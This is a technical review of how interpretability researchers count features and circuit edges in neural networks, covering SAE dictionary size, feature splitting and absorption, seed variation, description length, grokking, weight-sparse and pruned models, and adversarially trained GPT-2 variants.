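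The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it by keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output. If five nodes account for 50, 25, 10, 10 and 5 percent of the influence, an 80 percent cutoff keeps three and a 90 percent cutoff keeps four. The size of a published graph therefore depends on this cutoff, just as the size of an ACDC circuit depends on τ.

Both methods can include reconstruction errors as nodes, so the graph shows where the features fail to account for the computation. An error node counts as one node however much it contains. Suppose one behavior's circuit has 40 features and another's has 20 features and 5 error nodes. The second circuit has fewer nodes, but each error node could represent many features that the SAE failed to learn, so the smaller count doesn't show that the second behavior uses less of the network.

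## How dictionary size and feature splitting change the count

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before training, and they often train SAEs of several sizes on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small. A larger dictionary can raise L0, lower it or leave it the same, even though the model's activations haven't changed.

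In a simplified case, a small dictionary has one feature for the letter P, and a larger one has ten, each for P in a different context. Only one context applies at a time, so one feature is active with either dictionary. But a behavior's feature pool is the set of distinct features active anywhere on its prompts. If those prompts cover all ten contexts, the pool contains one P feature with the small dictionary and ten with the larger one.

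In the second case, an illustration from Leask and colleagues, the small dictionary has three features for colors and three for shapes. A blue square activates two of them. The larger dictionary has nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

In the third case, the larger dictionary replaces one feature with two finer ones that add up to it. Both are active whenever the old one was.

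| Change in the larger dictionary | Features active on one token | Feature pool |
|---|---|---|
| "P" splits by context | 1 → 1 | 1 → up to 10 |
| Colors and shapes merge | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |
| One feature becomes a sum of two | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |

### Splitting

The first case is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 in one of the first large studies of SAEs on a language model. Leask and colleagues recount that one feature in that study responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) cite these features as examples of splitting that uses up the dictionary without explaining more.

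*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The test uses the k most useful features to predict whether a word begins with a given letter. If the prediction improves sharply when k goes from one to two, the SAE has split the letter between at least two features. In the paper's example, this happened for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

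A split doesn't have to match any distinction the model makes. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 random features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two across a wide range of sparsity penalties, so the feature pool could be 500 times the true number of features. Makelov and colleagues also examined indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where one fact about the position of the names has only two possible values. Their SAE spread this fact over at least ten features, most of which were active on different prompts.

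The direction that an SAE splits into the most features may not affect the model's output. In another study in the same review, an SAE assigned 593 features to one high-variance direction, but ablating that direction had no effect on the output except at the first token. A second SAE, trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, assigned two features to that direction.

### Merging and absorption

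SAE training favors merging features because it penalizes or limits the number that are active. It favors one feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", even if the model represents color and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In the experiment Shi and colleagues summarize, the meta-SAE had 2,304 features and described each of 49,152 GPT-2 features with about four of them. An SAE's L0 of 50 could therefore correspond to as many as 200 parts, or fewer if the active features share parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the researchers didn't test whether the model uses the parts, so the meta-SAE doesn't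 provide a more basic unit to count.

Absorption also lowers L0. In this case a general feature stops responding wherever a more specific one is active. Suppose the word "short" activates one direction, w₁, for "starts with S" and another, w₂, for the word itself. The two are at right angles and have length 1, and w₂ never appears without w₁. An SAE can give its features these scores and directions:

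- feature 1 has the score (w₁ − δw₂) · x and the direction w₁;
- feature 2 has the score w₂ · x and the direction w₂ + δw₁.

On "short", x is w₁ + w₂, so the activations are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which equals x for any δ from 0 to 1. The activations sum to 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1. Feature 1 is then inactive on "short", so L0 is 1 instead of 2. This shows that the penalty rewards absorption, but it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would absorb, because the example omits biases and lets the directions have different lengths.

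Shi and colleagues report something very similar in Gemma-2-2B. One feature identified words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the logit for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

*A is for Absorption* found that absorption is more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with lower L0. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 35 percent, although the measure covers only spelling and depends on several cutoffs that the researchers chose by hand.

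Absorption can move L0 and the feature pool in opposite directions. Suppose a behavior involves naming the first letter of each of 100 words that begin with S, and a larger dictionary absorbs 30 of them. If the small dictionary had only the general feature, the larger one adds 30 word features to the pool. If the small dictionary already had a feature for each word, the pool stays the same while L0 falls by one on each of the 30 words. The larger dictionary could make the behavior look more or less complex, depending on what the smaller one contained and which count the researcher used.

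### When a larger dictionary raises L0

A small dictionary may not have room for every feature, so it combines features that often occur together, which is known as hedging. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for thunder and lightning, while a larger one might have a feature for each, so a sentence about a storm would activate two. L0 also rises when a larger dictionary includes a feature the smaller one left out. Leask and colleagues mention a large SAE with features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent.

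Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, suggest that one feature could become a sum of two. They used only the weights to classify features by their effect on the next layer's attention heads. A "query specialist" is a feature that would direct more than 95 percent of at least one head's attention to ten other features. On average across layers, query specialists made up 53.8 percent of features in the Gemma-2-9B dictionaries, which had 16,384 features, and 9.75 percent in the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries, which had 32,768.

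If both dictionaries had the same number of specialists, the percentage would be half as large in the Llama dictionary, or about 27 percent. But the Llama dictionary has only about 3,200 specialists per layer, compared with about 8,800 in the smaller dictionary, so dictionary size alone can't explain the difference. Liu and Deng propose that the larger dictionary splits some directions between features. A single feature with direction x could become two features with directions αx and (1 − α)x, where α is between 0 and 1. Each would have a proportionally smaller attention score, so both might fall below the cutoff.

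This remains a hypothesis, since Liu and Deng didn't measure splitting. They also compared two different models trained with different recipes. Each feature's score competes with the scores of all the others in the dictionary, so a larger dictionary makes the test harder to pass. The algebra also has a weakness, since a penalty on active features should discourage having two features with the same direction when one could do the same thing alone. A sum of two different directions is more plausible, especially if other concepts also use them.

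### The combined effect on L0 and error

Leask and colleagues observed the opposing effects in the same experiment. They converted a GPT-2 SAE with 768 features into one with 12,288 by doubling the dictionary four times. At each step, they compared the feature directions of the larger and smaller SAEs. They first added the larger SAE's features that had no close match in the smaller one, which raised L0. They then replaced groups of the smaller SAE's features with their counterparts from the larger one, which lowered L0 on average. Both changes usually improved the reconstruction.

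Two features counted as a close match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, or 0.4 for Gemma. Similarities vary continuously, so the number of features that count as new depends on the threshold.

Researchers largely determine an SAE's average L0 when they train it, so the experiment doesn't settle whether L0 rises or falls overall. In the GPT-2 experiments in the previous section, L0 rose with dictionary size because Ayonrinde had set it to a fixed percentage of the dictionary. With TopK, L0 is fixed at k whatever the dictionary size. If k = 2 and "blue" and "square" merge into one feature, the SAE needs only that feature for the blue square and uses the second active feature for something it previously left out, so the error falls while L0 stays at 2.

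At least in Gemma-2-9B, researchers have measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues give a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different sizes at layer 20:

unexplained share of the variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

where D is the dictionary size. The table shows the values of this curve, which aren't individual measurements.

| Dictionary size | Unexplained variance |
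|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% |
| 32,768 | 28.6% |
| 65,536 | 26.7% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% |

Each doubling of the dictionary size helps less than the one before, and extrapolating the curve gives a lower limit of 18.6 percent. At an L0 of 60, the active features therefore capture more of the same activation with a dictionary of 131,072 features than with one of 16,384.

The stated dictionary size can also overstate the number of usable features, because some never become active. Ayonrinde cites an SAE with 34 million features, of which 64.7 percent were "dead" in this sense, leaving about 12 million usable ones.

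### SAEs trained with different random seeds

Two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn different features, because training starts from random weights. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of 3,072 features that differed only in their random seed. Shi and colleagues report that 94 percent of the features in one matched a feature in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Several features could share the same match, so the two dictionaries may have less in common than the 94 percent figure suggests.

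Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a stricter test that pairs each feature with exactly one partner. They chose the pairing with the highest total similarity and averaged over all the pairs:

consistency = (1/D) × Σ |cosine similarity between feature i and its partner|

TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired features on a language model's activations. The average would be the same if every pair had a similarity of 0.80 or if four-fifths of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest were at right angles, so it doesn't show that 80 percent of the features were the same. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs with an L1 penalty shared as little as 30 percent of their features.

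Differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds may be partly avoidable. Under certain conditions, any two TopK SAEs with perfect reconstruction provably learn the same features, apart from their order and scale. The data must include enough different combinations of features, and no two sets of k active features may produce the same activation vector. In a small test on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. The proof doesn't cover SAEs for language models, whose reconstructions are imperfect.

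Training an SAE with a different seed doesn't necessarily change the count. Two TopK SAEs with k = 60 both have an L0 of 60, even if they have no features in common. The feature pool is probably less stable. In a study that Shi and colleagues review, the features that failed to reappear with a new seed mostly responded to rare details of wording and contributed little to the reconstruction. Each of these adds one to the pool, as does a feature that is active on every prompt, but adds little to the average L0.

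Combining pools from several seeds makes the total larger still. If two SAEs trained with different seeds each have a pool of 100 features for a behavior, and 80 of them match, the combined pool has 120. The extra 20 don't mean that the model uses more features. Counting separately for each seed and reporting how much the count varies would be more informative. If the pool for one behavior ranges from 90 to 115 across seeds, a pool of 105 for another behavior isn't clearly larger or smaller.

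The training recipe can matter more than the seed. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted features that respond to a single word and its variants. With one detection method, these were 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The models also differ, so the recipe may not explain the whole gap.

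But the number found in Llama Scope also depended heavily on the method. The first method used activations and found almost none, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the SAEs being converted from TopK to JumpReLU after training. A second method compared the features' directions with the model's representations of words and found 2,872 such features across 32 layers. All of them responded to their word at least once in the test text. This method considers only the top 1 percent of each layer by one of its criteria, so 2,872 isn't a complete count either.

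### Counting bits instead of features

One proposed correction charges for the size of the dictionary as well as for the number of active features. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a way to send a model's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the active features for every token, and also the decoder that turns them back into activations. The description length is the number of bits in the whole message. The decoder has to be sent only once, so with enough tokens its share of the total becomes negligible. For each active feature, the sender has to state which feature it is and how strongly it is active, so the cost per token is at most about

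L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for each activation. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits, although that would be exact and the SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance.

The formula penalizes extremely large dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider one with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is always 1. They report a total of 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the 1,999 bits for naming the feature by the 7 bits for its activation instead of adding them. Adding them gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

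The order of the active features doesn't matter, so a more efficient message specifies only which k features are active. There are C(D, k) ways to choose k features from a dictionary of D, so identifying the set takes log₂ C(D, k) bits. For D = 12,288 and k = 32, this is about 317 bits. Doubling D adds about one bit for each active feature, for a total of about 349. If the larger dictionary lowers L0 from 32 to about 29, the message is nearly the same length as before.

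This correction doesn't remove the effect of dictionary size. If the dictionary doubles and the number of active features (L0) stays at 32, the description length still rises by 10 percent. That increase is reasonable if the finer features carry useful information, such as the context in which a P appears, but if the split is arbitrary, the extra bits reflect the SAE rather than the model.

Description length can also favor or oppose a merger, depending on how often the features occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues use two features, A and B, that are either on or off. The SAE can represent them separately, or it can have three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". They charge each feature its entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to state whether it is on:

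H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The table applies this to an example in which A and B are each active on 10 percent of tokens.

| How often both are active | L0, separate | L0, merged | Bits, separate | Bits, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

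Merging lowers L0 in both rows, but it lowers the description length only when A and B usually occur together. A researcher choosing between SAEs by description length would reject the merger in the first row and accept it in the second.

The two dictionaries in this example contain the same information, so a perfect measure would give them the same score. Encoding the whole combination of features at once would do this. The second row would take 0.680 bits with either dictionary. But an SAE with thousands of features has far too many combinations to estimate how often each occurs. The result would also measure the amount of information in the activations and no longer count parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode features separately because they want people to be able to understand each one on its own.

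### Counting effective features

Entropy can also correct the feature pool, by giving less weight to features that are rarely active. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of all the activity on a set of prompts. The effective number of features is

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

N is 100 if 100 features are equally active, and close to 1 if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity. Dead features don't change N.

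The next table applies both corrections to small invented dictionaries. In the rows that start with ten features, each token activates one feature, and all ten are equally common. The bit counts are log₂ C(D, k), which leaves out the bits needed to encode the activation values.

| Change in the dictionary | L0 | Feature pool | Bits | Effective features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten features splits into ten | 1 → 1 | 10 → 19 | 3.3 → 4.2 | 10 → 12.6 |
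| All ten features split into ten | 1 → 1 | 10 → 100 | 3.3 → 6.6 | 10 → 100 |
| Three colors and three shapes merge into nine features | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 3.9 → 3.2 | 6 → 9 |
| Each of ten features becomes a sum of two | 1 → 2 | 10 → 20 | 3.3 → 7.6 | 10 → 20 |

The effective number corrects well when a single feature splits, but not at all when every feature splits equally, because the new features are then equally important. The merger changes L0 by a factor of 2 but description length by a factor of about 1.2. Description length exaggerates the effect of replacing one feature with a sum of two, because it encodes the two separately even though they are always active together.

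Real dictionaries fall between the first two rows. Ayonrinde found that feature frequencies in SAEs for GPT-2 small roughly follow Zipf's law, with the i-th most common feature's frequency proportional to 1/(i + 6.8). Similar values worked for dictionaries of different sizes. If this holds exactly, and activity is measured by how often a feature fires, the effective number is about 2,200 for a dictionary of 12,288 features and 3,400 for one of 24,576. Doubling the dictionary therefore raises the effective number by about 55 percent, so the correction removes a little under half of the increase.

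### Which comparisons hold up

The safest way to compare two behaviors in the same model is to count features for both with the same SAE, so that the dictionary size, training recipe and random seed are identical. The reconstruction error may still differ between the behaviors. If the SAE explains 90 percent of the variance on one and 80 percent on the other, the second may have a lower count only because the SAE left more variance unexplained. Fixing the error instead of L0, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

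If the comparison needs more than one SAE, as when the behaviors are in different models, the SAEs should have the same dictionary size, training and reconstruction error. Matching the error alone isn't enough, because the number of active features (L0) can still vary with dictionary size. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. The small dictionaries had a high L0 and features for tiny fragments of digits, while the large ones had a low L0 and features that resembled whole digits. The SAEs with the shortest descriptions were in between, with features for pen strokes.

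Even a matched comparison applies only to the dictionary size used. Suppose one behavior needs 40 features and another needs 60 with a dictionary of 16,000 features, but they need 30 and 28 with a dictionary of 65,000. Because the order reverses, neither result establishes which behavior uses more of the network. Repeating the count with several dictionary sizes and seeds would reveal such reversals.

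Using the same SAE for two behaviors may also bias the comparison. In an artificial test that Shi and colleagues review, some features were much more common than others, and the SAEs recovered almost none of the rare ones. If language-model SAEs behave similarly, one trained mostly on English text and computer code might have many specific features for Python and only a few broad ones for Basque. A single Python feature could then cover what takes several features in Basque, or the SAE could miss most of what distinguishes the Basque text. Either would change the count even if the model handled both languages the same way. Training an SAE on equal amounts of Python and Basque would test this directly.

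## Comparing counts between models that do the same task

Most of the comparisons so far are between two behaviors in one model. Researchers can also compare two models on the same behavior. They train two networks to give the same answers, count the parts in both with the same method, and check whether one uses fewer. This is closer to the choice that a speed prior would influence, because training selects one of many networks that fit the same data.

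Differences in performance or training can spoil the comparison. A model that is worse at the task may use fewer parts because it does less of the task, and extra training may change the count whatever its purpose. A good experiment therefore matches the models' performance and gives them the same amount of training. Using more than one kind of count also helps, because a difference that appears in both edges and features is less likely to come from how either is counted.

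### Grokking

Researchers can also compare a single network at two points in its training. In grokking, a network first learns to answer every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, it suddenly starts getting the new ones right too. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, counted the neurons a network used before and after this change.

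Their task was (40,3) parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. The network had one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

The researchers ranked neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them in order, starting with those with the smallest weights. The *active subnetwork* is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gives the same answers as the full network on every input in a chosen set. The network's *effective sparsity* is the number of neurons in this subnetwork, so a lower number means a sparser network. Effective sparsity is therefore a circuit size measured in neurons, with a threshold of perfect agreement.

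Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new examples rose. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of the 1,000 neurons. The network answered every training example correctly both before and after this change, but with very different numbers of neurons. Before the change, however, its accuracy on new examples was at chance, so the experiment doesn't compare two ways of computing parity.

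Merrill and colleagues attribute the fall to weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights. Once the network fits the training examples, almost no error is left to reduce, so weight decay has more influence. Shortly before the change, the weights of the neurons in the final subnetwork began growing rapidly, while most other neurons' weights shrank toward zero. The pattern was the same with a tenth of the weight decay, and with a product of four numbers instead of three. This supports the earlier suggestion that weight decay can favor settings that use less of the network, though training without weight decay would be a more direct test.

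Training didn't find the smallest possible solution, however. A network can compute the parity of three numbers with eight neurons, one for each combination of values, and the researchers found a way to do it with six. It is also possible with four. If X is the sum of the three numbers, the output is

1 + 2 × max(0, X − 1) − max(0, X + 1) − max(0, −X − 1)

where one neuron supplies the constant 1. For X = 3, 1, −1 and −3, this gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, which are the correct products. None of the five runs reached this solution. Weight decay penalizes large weights and not the number of neurons, so there is no particular reason to expect the minimum. Searching the trained networks more thoroughly wouldn't necessarily have found it either, because a circuit search can only find solutions that a network already contains.

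### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits smaller. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name.

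The nodes in this study are much smaller than attention heads or MLP blocks. Each is one neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A circuit in which one neuron reads one number and writes one number therefore has three nodes and two edges.

For each task, the researchers used gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep, with a penalty on the number kept. They replaced the other nodes with their average activations over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task. The loss on a prompt is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits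 to fit the task better.

One study compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges on average across the tasks, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Ablating a circuit while keeping the rest of the sparse model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

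The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The sparse models had smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues estimate that such models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because current hardware is built for dense matrices. More training improved the sparse models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

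### How much of the difference comes from counting weights

Gao and colleagues search for circuits by removing nodes, but compare them by counting edges. In a dense model, nearly every pair of nodes that can connect has a nonzero weight between them. Sparse training removes most of those weights before the search begins.

Suppose a circuit in a dense model has 100 nodes that each feed into 100 others, for a total of 10,000 edges. If only 1 percent of the weights were nonzero and they were spread at random, the same nodes would have about 100 edges, so the circuit would look 100 times smaller by edge count. If one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, a sparse circuit could have nearly eight times as many nodes as a dense one and still have one-sixteenth as many edges.

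Real circuits have more connections than random sets of nodes because the search keeps nodes that work together. For example, the quotation-mark circuit has 9 edges among 12 nodes. A 16-fold reduction in edges is therefore consistent with anything from a substantial reduction in nodes to none.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this directly in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the trained model's weights and trained it further to recover its accuracy. With 70 percent of the weights removed, accuracy returned to within a few points of the original, but with 90 percent removed it stayed about 20 points lower.

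The behaviors were decisions about 100 classes of image, such as whether a picture shows an American alligator. For each class, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. The circuits from different models initially agreed with their models to different degrees, so Zhang trimmed them all to the same level of agreement for each class, using a measure that corrects for chance.

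The pruned models' circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the original model's with 70 percent of weights removed, and about 9 times fewer with 90 percent removed. Removing weights evenly would have made the circuits 3.3 and 10 times smaller. The pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes, however. The original model's circuits contained 15.0 percent of its 74,160 nodes on average, and those of the four main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The large reduction in weights therefore resulted from the pruning and was not a sign that the decisions needed fewer parts.

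Zhang also gave the original model the same further training without removing any weights. The further training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning 70 percent of the weights added another 0.58. Without this control, some of the effect of further training would have looked like an effect of pruning.

The node-count result could depend on the ablation method, because the pruned models were more sensitive to replacing random nodes with averages. In a smaller test with 20 classes, Zhang instead replaced nodes with activations from other images. One model with 70 percent of its weights removed still had larger circuits than the original, while a model with 90 percent removed showed no clear difference. The pruned models did not have clearly smaller circuits in any setting tested.

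These results don't refute the 16-fold difference. Zhang removed weights from a network already trained to classify images, while Gao and colleagues trained their models under the restriction, which could lead a model to organize its computation differently.

Jacob Drori repeated their experiment in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), using models trained on simple stories and counting nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified version of indirect object identification. On the third task, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Part of the difference in edges therefore probably reflects fewer nodes, at least on some tasks.

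### Whether the small circuits are real

Drori also found reasons to distrust the circuit sizes. One test changed the correct next word from "he" to "is" after a clause about a man, and from "she" to "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had never learned to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10, for a similar loss. But a search that can build a circuit for a behavior the model doesn't have may also find shortcuts for one that it does.

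Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every prompt used in the search named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it wasn't relying on the opposite-gender rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender.

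Part of the trouble is that each transformer layer first rescales its input, dividing it by a measure of the input's size. Removing nodes makes the input smaller, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 to the correct answer's score, and a circuit keeps only four of them. If the rest of the input also shrinks by a factor of five, rescaling brings the four nodes' total back to 20. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

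Zhang limited this amplification in the image classifier. Without the limit, the circuits of the original model and the model with 70 percent of its weights removed became less faithful than those of the model with 90 percent removed. This made pruned circuits look smaller. Two models can therefore differ in circuit size because one benefits more from rescaling than the other.

Drori's criticisms apply only partly to Gao and colleagues' results. Gao and colleagues replaced the omitted nodes with averages, while Drori set them to zero, which nearly always gave smaller circuits. Drori suggests that averages may give more faithful circuits, but with averages the pronoun circuits have about 100 nodes. It is still unclear whether sparse models have smaller circuits when the search must find faithful ones.

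### Adversarial training

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares edges and features in the same pair of models. It does so using adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make it fail. The alterations were small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, chosen to raise the model's loss.

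All seven models started as the same copy of GPT-2 small and were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. One, which Elimadi calls the standard model, had ordinary training, and the other six had adversarial training of different strengths. The main comparison is between the standard model and the most robust of the six. The attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Both models chose the correct name on more than 99 percent of 1,000 indirect-object prompts, so they were well matched on this behavior.

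Elimadi trained a BatchTopK SAE on each model at the same layer, with 12,288 features and an average L0 of 32. Because the training settings fix the average L0, it can't show an overall difference between the models. Elimadi instead counted the distinct features that were active on at least one prompt at any of the three names or the last token.

| Count for indirect object identification | Standard model | Robust model |
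|---|---|---|
| Feature pool | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 90% of the total attribution | 343 | 276 |

The robust model's pool was 26 percent smaller. Retraining the SAEs with two other random seeds gave pools of 1,634 and 1,556 for the standard model and 1,188 and 1,162 for the robust one. The difference between the models is therefore much larger than the variation between seeds. The robust model's SAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error, so its smaller pool wasn't due to the SAE leaving more out.

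With an average L0 of 32, both models would have about 128 active features over the four positions of a typical prompt. The robust model's smaller pool therefore means its prompts share more of their features, perhaps because the model has fewer features for particular names.

Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG and tested circuits of increasing size on 200 prompts. The table shows the smallest tested circuit that reached each faithfulness threshold.

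| Faithfulness threshold | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

This is a real example of the crossing curves described earlier. The standard model needs fewer edges at 70 percent, and the robust model needs far fewer at 90 and 95 percent. Elimadi doesn't regard a subnetwork below 85 percent as a circuit, because it doesn't reproduce the behavior well enough. At thresholds of 85 percent and above, the robust model never needs more edges than the standard model, but it needs anywhere from the same number to one-eighth as many, depending on the threshold.

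### How firm the edge counts are

Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, and each size above 1,000 edges was about twice the previous one. If faithfulness rises steadily between the tested sizes, the standard model reaches 95 percent somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges and the robust model between 1,000 and 2,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 16. At 90 percent, it could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. At 80 and 85 percent, where the models tied, their true circuit sizes could still differ by almost a factor of two.

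The faithfulness scores behind the table show that some of its entries are fragile.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At 2,000 edges, the standard model is one percentage point short of the 90 percent threshold. With a threshold of 89 percent, it would need 2,000 edges instead of 4,000, and its disadvantage would fall from a factor of four to a factor of two.

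The robust model's faithfulness also drops from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. It first reaches 0.95 at 2,000 edges but stays above that level only from 8,000. If circuit size were defined as the smallest size from which faithfulness stays at or above the threshold, the robust model's circuit size at 0.95 would be 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and the difference between the models would be a factor of two instead of eight.

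For the main results, Elimadi selects edges by score alone, so some of them may not connect to the output. Building the circuits with a greedy search that keeps them connected made them substantially more faithful overall. With that search, the thresholds would probably come at smaller sizes, and the shift might differ between the two models.

The advantage at high thresholds did appear in other models. All six adversarially trained models reached 90 percent faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95 percent with 2,000. However, Elimadi compared all six with the same standard model and didn't repeat the standard training with other random seeds. If that model happened to need unusually many edges to approach full faithfulness, every comparison would show the same difference.

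A second pair of models, trained on a different web-text dataset called FineWeb, partly addresses this. The standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90 percent and 8,000 at 95 percent, compared with 1,000 and 2,000 for the robust one. At 70 percent, the standard model needed 1,000 edges and the robust one 512, the reverse of the first pair's order. The robust model therefore needed fewer edges in both pairs only at the high thresholds.

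The study tests one model architecture and one kind of attack, and the models are equally good at only one behavior. On Greater-Than, the standard model scored 0.67 and the robust one 0.44. The robust model had a smaller feature pool there too, 360 compared with 563, and needed fewer edges at 95 percent, but those differences may only reflect its worse performance on the task. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and other researchers have yet to repeat the experiment.

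### Whether different counts agree

The six adversarially trained models also show whether the feature pool and the edge count change together. The next table orders them from weakest to strongest training, judged roughly by the size of the feature pool. The attack size is a percentage of the average length of a token's vector. The second column gives the weight of the attacked text in the training loss.

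| Attack size | Weight of attacked text | Feature pool (average of three seeds) | Edges at 85% | Edges at 90% | Edges at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,601 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 20% | 1,408 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 1,371 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 1,370 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 50% | 1,266 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
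| 10% | 50% | 1,182 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

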